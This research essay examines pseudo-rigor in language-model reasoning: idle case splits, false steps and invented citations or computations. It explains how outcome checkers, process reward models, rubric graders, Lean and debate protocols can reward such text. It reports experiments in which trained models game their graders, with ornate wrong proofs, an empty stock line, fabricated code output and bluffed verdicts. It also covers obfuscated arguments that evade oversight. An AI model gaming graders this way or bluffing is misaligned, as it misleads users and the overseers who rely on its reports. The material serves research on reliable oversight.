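# Pseudo-rigor in AI reasoning: fake calculations, idle formalism and invented references

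## What pseudo-rigor is and how reasoning gets checked

Pseudo-rigor is the use of equations, citations, case splits, formal notation and other marks of careful reasoning to raise a reader's confidence in a conclusion without supporting that conclusion. Human authors have always produced some. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a paper on mathematical discovery with AI, jokes that mathematicians prove things by intimidation, authority, citation and obfuscation, then adds that large language models learned the citation and authority methods "all too well". These models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce a page with the layout and vocabulary of a journal proof in seconds.

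AI models sometimes write genuine proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. Shao, Luo and colleagues trained the model against a grader that evaluates proofs. This general kind of training may also contribute to the spread of imitation proofs, because a grader may reward a proof's appearance as well as its substance.

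### Three forms and a test

Pseudo-rigor takes three forms. An idle element is true but irrelevant to the conclusion. A false element is a wrong step presented as derived or established. An invented element refers to something that does not exist, such as a paper nobody wrote or a computation nobody ran.

A "proof" that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upward splits into two cases. If n is even, n² and n are both even, so adding 41 makes the total odd. If n is odd, n² and n are both odd, so their sum is even and adding 41 again makes the total odd. The value is always odd, and therefore it is prime.

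The split is valid and covers every case, but the claim is false. At n = 40 the value is 1600 + 40 + 41 = 1681, which is 41². Spot checks of smaller values would make the claim look true, because *Euler's prime-producing polynomial revisited* (Heffernan, Lord and MacHale, 2024) tabulates the values for n = 0 to 39 and all forty are prime.

A reader can test an element of an argument by corrupting or deleting it. If the conclusion loses support, the element is load-bearing; otherwise it is idle. Deleting the even-odd split from the proof leaves only the assertion that the value is always prime, which has as much support as it did before. Changing the problem also shows that the split is idle. If 9 replaces 41, every line of the split still holds, even though n = 0 now gives 9, which is not prime.

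Whether a step is idle depends on the conclusion it is meant to support. Heffernan and colleagues prove that no prime below 41 ever divides n² + n + 41. Splitting that proof into twelve correct cases, one for each prime from 2 to 37, would make it look far more thorough than the even-odd version, but it still would not show that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n. The same steps would prove that the first forty values are prime, because those values are all below 41² and a composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root. A grader who marks the steps without considering the conclusion therefore cannot tell whether they are idle.

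The example also contains a false step, the inference from "odd" to "prime". If it included the sentence "a computer search up to n = 10,000 found no exception", it would contain an invented step too, since any real search would have found an exception at n = 40. Deletion alone does not expose steps like these, because an argument may depend on them completely. The reader also has to ask whether the step is true and whether what it refers to exists.

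Real proofs by language models fail in this way. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, audited eight proofs that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three questions from First Proof, a set of ten problems that mathematicians took from their own research. One question was whether a certain probability measure from quantum field theory is equivalent to a shifted copy of itself, and the correct answer is no. In one attempt the model wrote that the measure is equivalent to a simpler one and added, "This is a fundamental result in constructive field theory." The statement is false in three dimensions, though the rest of the proof follows correctly from it. All eight proofs depended on at least one unsupported claim. The audit confirmed no fabricated citations, although the First Proof mathematicians had found invented lemmas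 in the output of stronger models. Eight proofs by one mid-tier model are too few to show how common each form is.

The corruption test can also have a different target, the model that wrote the text. A step may be essential to the argument on the page and yet have had no effect on the answer the program gave. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measure that effect. They shift the numbers in a step by small random amounts, cue the model to state its final result at once, and record how much its confidence in the original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps shifted too. Their score for a step s averages the sizes of the two effects:

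TTS(s) = ½ (|effect with intact context| + |effect with corrupted context|)

The second run guards against a weakness of simple deletion, which can make useful steps look idle. If a solution reaches the same result by two independent routes, the conclusion still follows after either one is removed, even though neither is idle.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) test the two questions separately in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They cut the written reasoning short to see whether the model had already reached its answer. They also check whether a second model can recover an answer from the reasoning without seeing the question. A text can do well on one test and badly on the other. The first test concerns faithfulness, the degree to which written reasoning reports what determined the answer. Pseudo-rigor concerns the quality of the written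 argument, and an unfaithful text can still be a good proof.

Pseudo-rigor differs from an honest error, which is a slip in working that was actually done, such as a multiplication written out with one wrong digit. A reader who redoes the working will find the slip. When an argument relies on "a standard result", there may be no working to redo. The distinction is blurry, because a reader can't always tell from a wrong step on the page whether it is an honest error or pseudo-rigor.

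Hallucinations are what Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call "confident, plausible falsehoods" in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. An invented citation is both a hallucination and pseudo-rigor, but the two can occur separately. A made-up birthday is a hallucination with no pretense of rigor, and the even-odd split is pseudo-rigor even though every line of it is true.

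Pseudo-rigor, unlike deception, does not require an aim to mislead. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes fabricated reasoning as a move toward "implicit deception", but a reader can show that a case split is idle without knowing anything about what produced it.

### How reward shapes what a model writes

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next fragment of an enormous body of human text. Developers then refine it, often by reinforcement learning. In that setting the model is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over the texts it may write. The policy writes several solutions to a problem. A verifier, which can be anything that scores an output, gives each solution a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal parameters so that high-scoring solutions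 become more likely, and the cycle repeats over many problems. In a common version the quantity to maximize is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where r(x, y) is the reward for text y on problem x, and the KL term is a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, was rewarded during training. The model had to put its final answer in a specified place, such as inside a box. One rule compared that answer with the known one, another checked the format, and the two scores counted equally. The answer score is an outcome reward, meaning that it depends only on the final answer. Because the whole text receives a single score, training reinforces an idle case split in a correct solution along with the step that solved the problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook,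 lists this poor assignment of credit among the weaknesses of outcome rewards.

The DeepSeek team kept learned graders out of this training because it had observed that they were open to reward hacking, in which the trained reward rises while the intended objective stays flat or falls. Wang and colleagues write r* for what the developers want and r̃ for the score the verifier gives, and call the difference r* − r̃ the proxy gap. Theorists have tried to state exactly when optimization widens this gap. The basic difficulty is that a score compresses a whole text into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can receive the same score. Training on that score then doesn't favor the valid proof, and the fabricated one may be easier to produce.

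DeepSeek later returned to learned graders. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes how the full DeepSeek-R1 was first trained on reasoning with rule-based rewards, then in a final stage on all kinds of tasks, which introduced rewards learned from preferences. Models in use have often been trained with several verifiers in this way, each with its own gaps.

### What each verifier reads, and what gets past it

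An answer checker checks only the final answer. If a model is asked whether n² + n + 41 is always prime and replies "no, because n = 10 gives 151, which is 11 × 13", it gets full marks, even though 151 is prime and 11 × 13 is 143. Shao and colleagues point out that a model can reach correct answers "through flawed logic or fortunate errors", and that proof problems often have no final answer to compare.

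A process reward model (PRM) is a model that scores each step of a written solution. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which the model takes the problem and the steps so far and returns a number between 0 and 1. It learns from solutions in which people or automatic procedures have labeled each step. If the labels record only correctness, every line of the even-odd split deserves a high score.

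Verifiers also produce false positives, meaning they accept wrong or unsupported outputs. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that PRMs often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps, and traces this partly to the training data. Even a failed solution usually contains many correct steps before its first decisive error, so "correct" labels outnumber "incorrect" ones, which biases the model toward approving steps. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) cites earlier evidence that PRMs rely on shallow cues of consistency rather than on how the steps depend on each other.

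The way step scores are combined also matters. If the reward is a sum of marks between 0 and 1, each additional correct step raises it, relevant or not. This encourages padding, meaning steps, reasons or citations that do no inferential work. If each mark is instead the logarithm of a probability, as in the textbook's formula, the best possible mark is zero and every further step tends to lower the total, which favors very short solutions. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), another survey, cites reports of models that insert many correct but unnecessary steps and of models that write hardly any, with no gain in accuracy in either case. Zheng and colleagues describe a proposed fix that bases the objective on the lowest step score instead of the sum, so that extra steps cannot raise the reward.

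Zheng and colleagues consider process reward models (PRMs) easier to hack than outcome-based rewards because a policy can produce "verbose but vacuous" steps. They support this indirectly, reporting that in one large dataset of labeled steps, length varied more between steps than between solutions (standard deviations of 71.7 and 50.6 tokens). This shows that the signal is noisy, but not that a policy has exploited it.

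A rubric grader reads the whole solution against a marking scheme. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), the grader receives a reference proof and gives a score from 0 to 7, with partial credit for correct intermediate reasoning even when the final answer is wrong. Shao and colleagues use a coarser scale: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. Whether such a grader avoids rewarding pseudo-rigor depends heavily on the scheme. For example, a rubric with a point for "considers all cases" would give credit for the even-odd split.

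The grader can also produce pseudo-rigor. Shao and colleagues trained their grader to match expert scores, with a reward of 1 − |predicted score − expert score|. It could earn full reward on a flawed proof by predicting the right score while listing faults that did not exist, so they trained another model to check whether the listed faults were real.

Many rubric graders are LLM judges, language models prompted or trained to grade another model's output. Their instructions can be strict. One prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tells the judge to go line by line and to reject vague justifications such as "clearly" or "by a standard argument". Such phrases often mark a gap, but the gap remains if the phrase is deleted. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee built an audit tool that searches for such wording and then asks a small model whether the proof depends on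 the flagged claim without justifying it. The tool found problems in four of their eight proofs. The four it missed contained no such wording, but they applied a real theorem outside its conditions or used a formula in a setting where it fails. A policy trained against this tool could improve its score just by avoiding such wording.

In training, human raters usually choose the better of two answers. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains against that model. Wang and colleagues list authoritative tone, formatting and length among the features that win approval. They say length helps partly because people find complex answers hard to evaluate. *State over Tokens* (2025) warns that text resembling systematic deliberation can raise readers' trust without justifying it. A rater who checks every step is a strong verifier, but checking a research proof can take an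 expert days.

A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean would reject the jump from "odd" to "prime". It would accept idle lemmas alongside a valid proof, since they don't affect the conclusion. It cannot establish whether the formal statement means what its author intended. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives an example from CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems. The original problem concerned an infinite word with a given minimal period. The formal version ruled out every shorter period, including zero, although any word trivially repeats after a shift of zero places. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and since anything follows from a contradiction, a model proved the theorem without doing any combinatorics. The formal version has since been corrected. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a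 dataset of graduate algebra problems, screens for eleven suspicious patterns of this sort, such as a statement that some object exists with no condition on what it must be.

### Three candidate causes

One explanation for pseudo-rigor is that models imitate scholarly writing. Pretraining text is full of proofs, citations and phrases like "it is well known", and a model that reproduces the patterns of this writing will also reproduce its outward signs of rigor. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that model output systematically resembles human reasoning because models are trained on human explanations. If imitation is the main cause, pseudo-rigor should already be common before any reinforcement learning.

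Scoring also rewards guesses. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing beats abstaining whenever p is above zero. If a wrong answer loses c points, guessing is better only when p exceeds c/(1 + c), which is one half for a one-point penalty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of their 2026 paper, compare this to students bluffing in written exams. They asked an open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew the date, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

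This explanation accounts for invented and false elements better than idle ones, since a redundant case split gains no credit when only the answer is checked. It predicts that pseudo-rigor will be most common where a model lacks knowledge and will decline when abstaining is no longer penalized. Part of Kalai and colleagues' argument, however, concerns pretraining and so is closer to the explanation based on imitation. They show that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the text contains no errors.

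The remaining possible cause is training against a verifier that scores reasoning on how coherently it reads. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if a process reward model rewards plausible-looking steps, the policy "may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable". If this is the cause, pseudo-rigor should increase during training, and the verifier's score should rise while an independent measure of correctness does not. Replacing the verifier should also change the outcome, even with the same starting model and problems.

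The causes can also work together, as when a model picks up phrases by imitation and a reward then reinforces some of them. A fabricated lemma in a finished commercial model's output is therefore weak evidence of which cause produced it. More informative evidence comes from experiments that train copies of one model, vary only the verifier, and compare what the copies learn to write.

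## Theory: when a checker rewards the look of proof

Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. When a model is trained against a verifier, the measure is the verifier's score. How badly the score fails as a measure depends on the verifier's errors and on what the model can write.

### Filtering a fixed pool

The simplest case involves no training. A model writes many proofs and a verifier decides which to keep. Let p_i be the base rate of type i, meaning its share of everything the model writes, and a_i the acceptance rate, the probability that the verifier accepts a proof of that type. The share of type i among the accepted proofs is

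p_i a_i / Σ_j p_j a_j

Suppose that on a hard problem, 2 percent of the model's attempts are valid, 8 percent are polished but invalid and 90 percent are plainly invalid. The verifier accepts 95 percent of the valid attempts, 60 percent of the polished but invalid ones and 2 percent of the plainly invalid ones. These numbers are hypothetical but plausible. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a language model that accepted 33.6 percent of the wrong answers it graded on a set of competition problems.

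The three products are 0.019, 0.048 and 0.018, which add up to 0.085. Accepted proofs are therefore about 22 percent valid, 56 percent polished fakes and 21 percent plain failures. An accepted proof is eleven times as likely to be valid as a random attempt, but fakes still outnumber valid proofs because the model writes four times as many fakes as valid proofs.

This formula includes two of the candidate causes of pseudo-rigor. Imitation of scholarly text can raise the base rate of polished fakes, and a weak verifier raises their acceptance rate. Raising either rate has little effect if the other is close to zero.

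### What training adds

Training changes the base rates themselves. Suppose it maximizes the average reward R minus β times the KL penalty for leaving the base policy π0. The best possible policy is then

π*(y) ∝ π0(y) exp(R(y)/β)

To see why, let Z be the sum of π0(y) exp(R(y)/β) over all texts y. The objective for any policy π equals β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is zero exactly when π equals π*.

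Now let R be the acceptance rate, as if the verifier judged each text many times and averaged the verdicts. A valid proof's R is 0.35 higher than a polished fake's, which at β = 0.05 multiplies its odds relative to the fake by e⁷, or about 1,100. The odds of valid proofs to fakes therefore rise from 1:4 to about 274:1. The last column of the table describes a different problem, where the model can find no valid proof and its attempts are 92 percent plain failures and 8 percent polished fakes.

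| Type of proof | Base rate | Acceptance rate | Share of accepted proofs | Share after training, β = 0.05 | Same, with no valid proof in reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 2% | 0.95 | 22% | 99.6% | 0% |
| Polished but invalid | 8% | 0.60 | 56% | 0.4% | 99.99% |
| Plainly invalid | 90% | 0.02 | 21% | under 0.001% | 0.01% |

The same verifier and penalty lead to almost all valid proofs on one problem and almost all fakes on the other. The average score rises on both, from 8.5 to 95 percent on the first and from 6.6 to 60 percent on the second. The second problem illustrates Goodhart's law, because the score rises while the number of valid proofs stays at zero.

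Even if a better verifier accepted polished fakes half as often, at a rate of 0.30, they would still make up 96 percent of the output on the second problem. The rate has to drop below about 0.14 before plain failures outnumber them. On the first problem, the original verifier is good enough for valid proofs to end up in the majority as long as their base rate is above roughly 1 in 14,000. So the range of texts the policy can produce matters as much as the quality of the verifier.

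In practice the reach is narrower than the formula implies, because an algorithm can reinforce only what it samples. If 2 percent of attempts are valid proofs, a batch of eight contains at least one about 15 percent of the time. If only 1 in 10,000 is valid, fewer than one batch in a thousand contains one, and training may settle on fake proofs long before it finds a valid one.

The calculation also assumes that the verifier stays fixed, that training reaches the exact optimum, and that what the model learns on one problem has no effect on others. Prover-verifier games drop the first assumption by training the verifier along with the model. The choice of R as the acceptance rate matters most.

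### Errors that a policy can learn

Many verifiers give the same text the same verdict every time. With such a verifier, 60 percent of the polished fakes get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. Training then multiplies the weight of every accepted text, valid or not, by the same factor, exp(1/β), and the rejected texts almost disappear. On the first problem, the result is the accepted pool from the earlier calculation, 22 percent valid and 56 percent fake, instead of 99.6 percent valid.

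The effect of a verifier's errors depends on whether they are random or systematic. For random errors, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a simple law. It models training as a contest between good and bad outputs and finds that the direction of training depends only on the sign of J, the verifier's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. Accuracy rises to 1 if J is positive and falls to 0 if J is negative. The verifier in the example looks excellent by this measure, with a J of about 0.88 on the untrained model's output. But the law treats all invalid outputs alike and assumes that the false-positive rate does not rise as the model learns which fakes the verifier accepts.

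In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on decimal arithmetic and planted errors in an otherwise perfect checker. Random errors only slowed learning, as did rejecting correct answers in a certain format. When the checker accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stuck below its normal level. When it accepted any output containing "python", accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. The word alone was enough for an answer to be accepted, but the model learned to invent a calculation around it, writing a short program for the problem and then a block of "output" with an arbitrary number in it. In one example the true answer was 79.637 and the invented output was about −33.054.

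The initial false-positive rate did not predict these outcomes. Gupta and Joshi also conclude from their 58 studies that whether the policy can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) give the most general theory of verifier errors in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains a model against automatic checks. They assume a fixed verifier that returns only 0 or 1 and never rejects a correct output. They model training as gradient flow, which continuously follows the exact gradient of the average reward instead of taking noisy steps. Each output is correct (G), wrong but accepted (H, which they call a hack) or rejected (N).

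Since G and H earn the same reward, the balance between them depends on how the model's parameters tie the groups together. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the average directions in which the parameters must move to make each group more likely, and let q be the share of hacks among accepted outputs. This share grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term, leakage, is positive when the change that favors correct outputs over rejected ones also favors hacks over correct ones. This might happen if a model picks up the layout of a proof faster than its content. The second term, hack bias, is never negative, and for given directions it increases with q, so hacks that are already common get more of the reinforcement. In the simplest example Moya and colleagues give, a model with one output of each kind, the hacked share grows whenever hacks start out more common than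 correct outputs. In the worked example, polished fakes start out four times as common as correct outputs.

Accuracy can still improve while q grows if total acceptance rises fast enough. In a simulation where hacks started as 10 percent of accepted outputs, accuracy rose along with the reward. When they started at 30 percent, accuracy rose and then fell, and when they started at 50 percent, it fell throughout.

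Moya and colleagues then ask whether a developer could notice hacks. They assume the developer has a complete record of training, including every prompt, output, reward and gradient. If some accepted outputs were relabeled from correct to wrong, the verifier would still return the same rewards, so the record would stay the same. Therefore, no monitor working from this record alone can tell a run with hacks from a run without them, or guarantee to identify which accepted outputs are wrong. No adjustment based on the record, including the KL penalty, can guarantee fewer hacks without risking a loss of correct outputs. These limits apply to guarantees that hold for every possible labeling. Someone who knows some mathematics can rule out many labelings, so a monitor may well do better on a particular task.

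Fixing this problem requires information from outside the verifier. The proposed correction uses audits, which reveal whether some of the accepted outputs are actually correct. It pushes training away from the audited hacks without slowing the rise in acceptance. The formal guarantee holds only if the audits cover all the hacks the model produces.

They tried this on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, which had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the rest wrong. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent of answers were correct. With the correction, accuracy reached 97.2 percent when audits covered every accepted answer and 95.2 percent when they covered a quarter. The setup made hacking very easy,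 since the hint supplied the hack and the model had already practiced it in an earlier round of training. The experiment confirms that the mechanism exists but can't show how often it occurs in real training.

The theory applies to whatever the developer means by correctness. As Gupta and Joshi note, if the developer means valid reasoning, an answer checker also produces a false positive when it accepts a right answer with flawed working.

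### When an unsupported claim pays

A model can often choose between an unsupported claim that is reliably rewarded and a supported one that may fail. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) work out which choice training favors. In one of their tasks, a model reads a Python function and answers either that it is correct or that it has a bug. To claim a bug, the model must give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, and it earns a reward of r if the counterexample works. The answer "correct" is never checked and always earns b. They call it a bluff when the model answers "correct" for a buggy function.

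The training algorithm, GRPO, scores several answers to the same question and reinforces those above the group's average. If a working counterexample gets reward r and the model's counterexamples work with probability p, an honest attempt gets pr on average, while a bluff gets b. Training should therefore favor honesty when pr > b. With r = 1 and b = 0.5, a model whose counterexamples work 60 percent of the time does better by trying, while one whose counterexamples work 40 percent of the time does better by bluffing. The rewards are the same in both cases, so which behavior training favors also depends on the model's ability.

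Bottman and Oblomkov also test the scoring rule behind the guessing explanation, with a penalty of λ for a wrong answer. Adding λ to every payoff puts the rule in the same form, with b = λ for "I don't know" and r = 1 + λ for a right answer, and the threshold is again p = λ/(1 + λ). The roles are reversed, however, because the reliable payoff now goes to admitting ignorance. Rewards for guessing and rewards from a lax verifier are therefore more closely related explanations than they first appear.

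The full condition for a training step to increase honesty is

p̃ r/b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate weighted toward the questions on which the model still gives both verdicts. The term κ comes from functions that are correct. Rewarding the verdict "correct" on these also makes the model more likely to give it on buggy functions. The derivation assumes small steps and replaces each question's influence on every other question with an average.

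Bottman and Oblomkov compared the threshold with training runs in seven conditions, using models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters on logic puzzles, code and grade-school math. No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as at most 20 percent honest verdicts. Some runs slightly below 1 also avoided collapse, through the effect that gives the paper its title. A checker rewards only attempts that work, so attempts improve during training, and p may rise past the threshold before bluffs displace them. To isolate this effect, they replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the same average rate as at the start. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the checker runs avoided collapse and two were undecided.

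The term κ also explains why runs a little above the threshold move toward bluffing early in training and then recover. The term is large at first and shrinks as the model settles the easy verdicts. Too large a reward for honesty causes a different error. At pr/b = 3, two code models called only 45 and 52 percent of correct programs correct, compared with 80 and 74 percent before training. The authors suggest starting with a generous reward for checked claims and cutting it once the model has improved. On the harder logic puzzles, three runs on this schedule stayed at least 67 percent honest, while three that had the lower reward from the start ended between 20 and 47 percent.

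On the easier puzzles, the collapsed models still represented the truth internally, which fits bluffing better than ignorance. A simple classifier, fitted to the models' activations before training, still separated true from false cases after the models' answers no longer did.

Most of the measured thresholds rest on one or two runs at each end, and the models are small. The bluff in these experiments is also just a verdict, with no supporting argument. The theory predicts when unsupported claims win, but not whether a model will add equations and case splits to them. A model would have an incentive to do so if the verifier gave higher rewards to claims that looked supported.

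### Flaws that nobody can locate

A careful enough reader could expose the fakes described so far. Debate, a proposed training method, relies on flaws being findable in this way. Two models argue for opposing answers, each points out flaws in the other's case, and a judge who could not check the whole argument rules on one small disputed step. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people debated physics problems this way, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could find the mistake.

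Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors, picks some number X, and argues that there is no factor below X and none above it. A quick test shows that the number is composite, so one of the two claims must be false. But the opponent would have to factor the number to say which one, and to keep doing so as the dishonest debater splits each range further. The dishonest debater can also object to the honest side's proof that the test works, by saying that some step is wrong but that they can't tell which.

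Barnes and Christiano don't consider this example a practical threat, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that type. They worry more about the physics arguments, which had no such giveaway. A debater builds one by picking a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts the subclaim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats. After many rounds, the debater has either reached a true conclusion or accumulated substantial false claims from which almost anything follows.

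Deletion can't expose this flaw, or any other false step that the argument depends on, and spot checks rarely find it. If one step in a thousand is false, a judge who checks twenty at random will miss it 98 percent of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to fail only when they contain many flaws.

Later protocols have mostly made that conclusion precise. One, doubly-efficient debate, requires the debaters to write out the complete argument in steps a person can judge. This removes the problem, but the post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that the human-readable version can be far too long to produce even when the model's own computation is short.

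*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which the honest critic doesn't have to find the flaw. A prover breaks the claim into subclaims, and an estimator only has to assign each a probability. The prover earns points by showing that one of these probabilities is too high or too low. If one of q subclaims is false and nobody knows which, the estimator gives each a 1/q chance of being false. The prover can't point to any serious error in those numbers, so it gains very little by hiding the flaw.

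The protocol rejects some honest arguments because it requires them to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims cannot greatly change the probability of the conclusion. If no stable argument exists for a claim, the protocol rejects the claim even when it is true. The soundness guarantee also holds only on average over questions. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the coauthors found and corrected the error.

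*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the guarantee so that it holds for each individual question and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. The paper measures an argument's sensitivity by a number ρ. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and the prover says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the supposedly supportive papers must be misreported, so a critic who picks one of them at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching a lie. Here ρ is 4. If the prover says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one misreported paper can overturn it, and the critic would have to check all 50. The protocol lets the critic win outright against an argument that sensitive.

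For an argument with d levels of subclaims, the critic catches a false claim with probability at least ρ^(−d) in each debate. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if human judgment is a black box that answers questions one at a time.

This is a particular problem for proofs, because a proof is valid only if every step is. For a proof of n steps, ρ therefore equals n. Catching a single hidden error in a 50-step proof with 95 percent confidence would take about 150 random checks, which is more work than reading all 50 steps. Debate saves effort on arguments that pool many pieces of evidence, whereas a chain of deductions needs a verifier that can check every step, such as a proof assistant.

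Debate has still helped somewhat in training on mathematics. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model against a weaker judge that decided whether final answers were correct. Adding a critic slowed the model's exploitation of the judge and raised peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 percent. These gains came only after they limited the length of critiques, because in early trials the critic won almost every debate by writing at length.

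## Training experiments with graders that score the reasoning

Theory predicts that a model will learn to produce whatever a grader wrongly rewards, if it can. Several teams have tested this by training models against graders that score reasoning, then measuring output quality some other way.

### A process reward model as the only reward

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. The only reward was the score from a PRM. The team tracked the accuracy of final answers separately, but it did not affect the reward.

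The experiments used two process reward models (PRMs), each with a different way of turning step scores into a reward. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and the reward is the estimate after the last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first wrong step, and the reward is the lowest step score.

Under the Skywork PRM, reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3 to 4 percent. The policy wrote elaborate but flawed solutions, a result Tiwari and colleagues call "performative complexity". Under the Qwen PRM, reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had stopped attempting the problems and gave the same output every time: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

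That sentence contains no mistake, so a grader that looks for mistakes won't mark it down. Zheng and colleagues describe a fix that removes the incentive for padding by basing the reward on the lowest step score. But an extra step can then lower the reward, so the safest solution has almost no content.

The two runs used the same starting model and problems and differed only in the grader. One run produced ornate but wrong solutions, and the other produced an empty opening line. Imitation of scholarly text can't explain this difference, because both models had learned from the same text.

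Tiwari and colleagues then asked how much of the Skywork reward came from wording. They took the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME, which it had not trained on, and had them rephrased by a language model that was supposed to leave the mathematics alone. The untrained model's solutions scored 0.246 on average, the trained policy's scored 0.641, and the rephrased versions of the latter scored 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared is

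(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 ≈ 43 percent

They attribute this 43 percent to style. The figure could be too high, because rephrasing can also blur a step or introduce an error, and the comparison includes no rephrased solutions from the untrained model. In a separate test on ordinary solutions, rephrasing lowered scores by only about 0.02, which suggests that it does little damage by itself. Subtracting 0.02 from the drop would still leave about 38 percent, but that test used a larger Skywork PRM, so the correction is only rough.

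The 43 percent figure could equally be too low as a measure of pseudo-rigor. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the rest of the gain to content, but a policy that gets almost every answer wrong can't have added much sound mathematics. Rephrasing changes the wording but not the equations, the number of steps or the overall layout. If the PRM rewards those features too, the rephrased solutions keep that part of the reward.

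The bigger limitation is that the policy could solve almost none of the problems. Its accuracy was 3 to 4 percent, or about one of the 30 problems in an AIME year. When a policy can't find valid solutions, training can only reinforce flawed ones, whichever grader is used. The experiment therefore doesn't show how training with the Skywork PRM would affect a policy that could already solve a third of the problems. Frontier models now solve most AIME problems, so the comparable case for them would be questions they almost never get right.

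The Qwen PRM failed within 100 steps once a policy began training against it, though tests on fixed solutions had given little sign that it would. When the team inserted an unjustified assumption into a solution, the Qwen PRM cut the score by 0.78 on average, while the larger Skywork PRM cut it by 0.15. The Qwen PRM also resisted gradient-based attacks, which use a grader's internal workings to search for text that inflates its score.

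### Why PRMs approve wrong steps

Part of the problem is that process reward models (PRMs) learn from data in which most steps are correct. PRM800K, for example, is a widely used collection of solutions with a label on each step. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues found that 73.1 percent of its steps are correct, although only 14.2 percent of its complete solutions are. On PRMBench, a test of step-level grading, the Qwen PRM approved 69.3 percent of the wrong steps and rejected only 4.3 percent of the right ones.

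Agrawal and colleagues retrained this PRM with a method they call PRISM. Standard training teaches a PRM to judge separately whether each step is correct. PRISM gives the PRM two candidate next steps for the same partial solution and trains it to score the correct one higher. This requires wrong steps that look plausible. To get them without new human labels, PRISM takes a later step from the same solution and treats it as wrong because it comes too early. For example, stating the roots of a quadratic equation before deriving them counts as wrong even if the roots are right.

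Retraining improved the PRM, but it still approved 47.1 percent of wrong steps and rejected 12.7 percent of right ones. Among PRMBench's nine categories, the original PRM did worst on redundancy, with 49.1 points out of 100, and the retrained versions reached at most 53.5. A grader that detects redundancy this poorly does little to discourage idle steps when it is used to train a policy.

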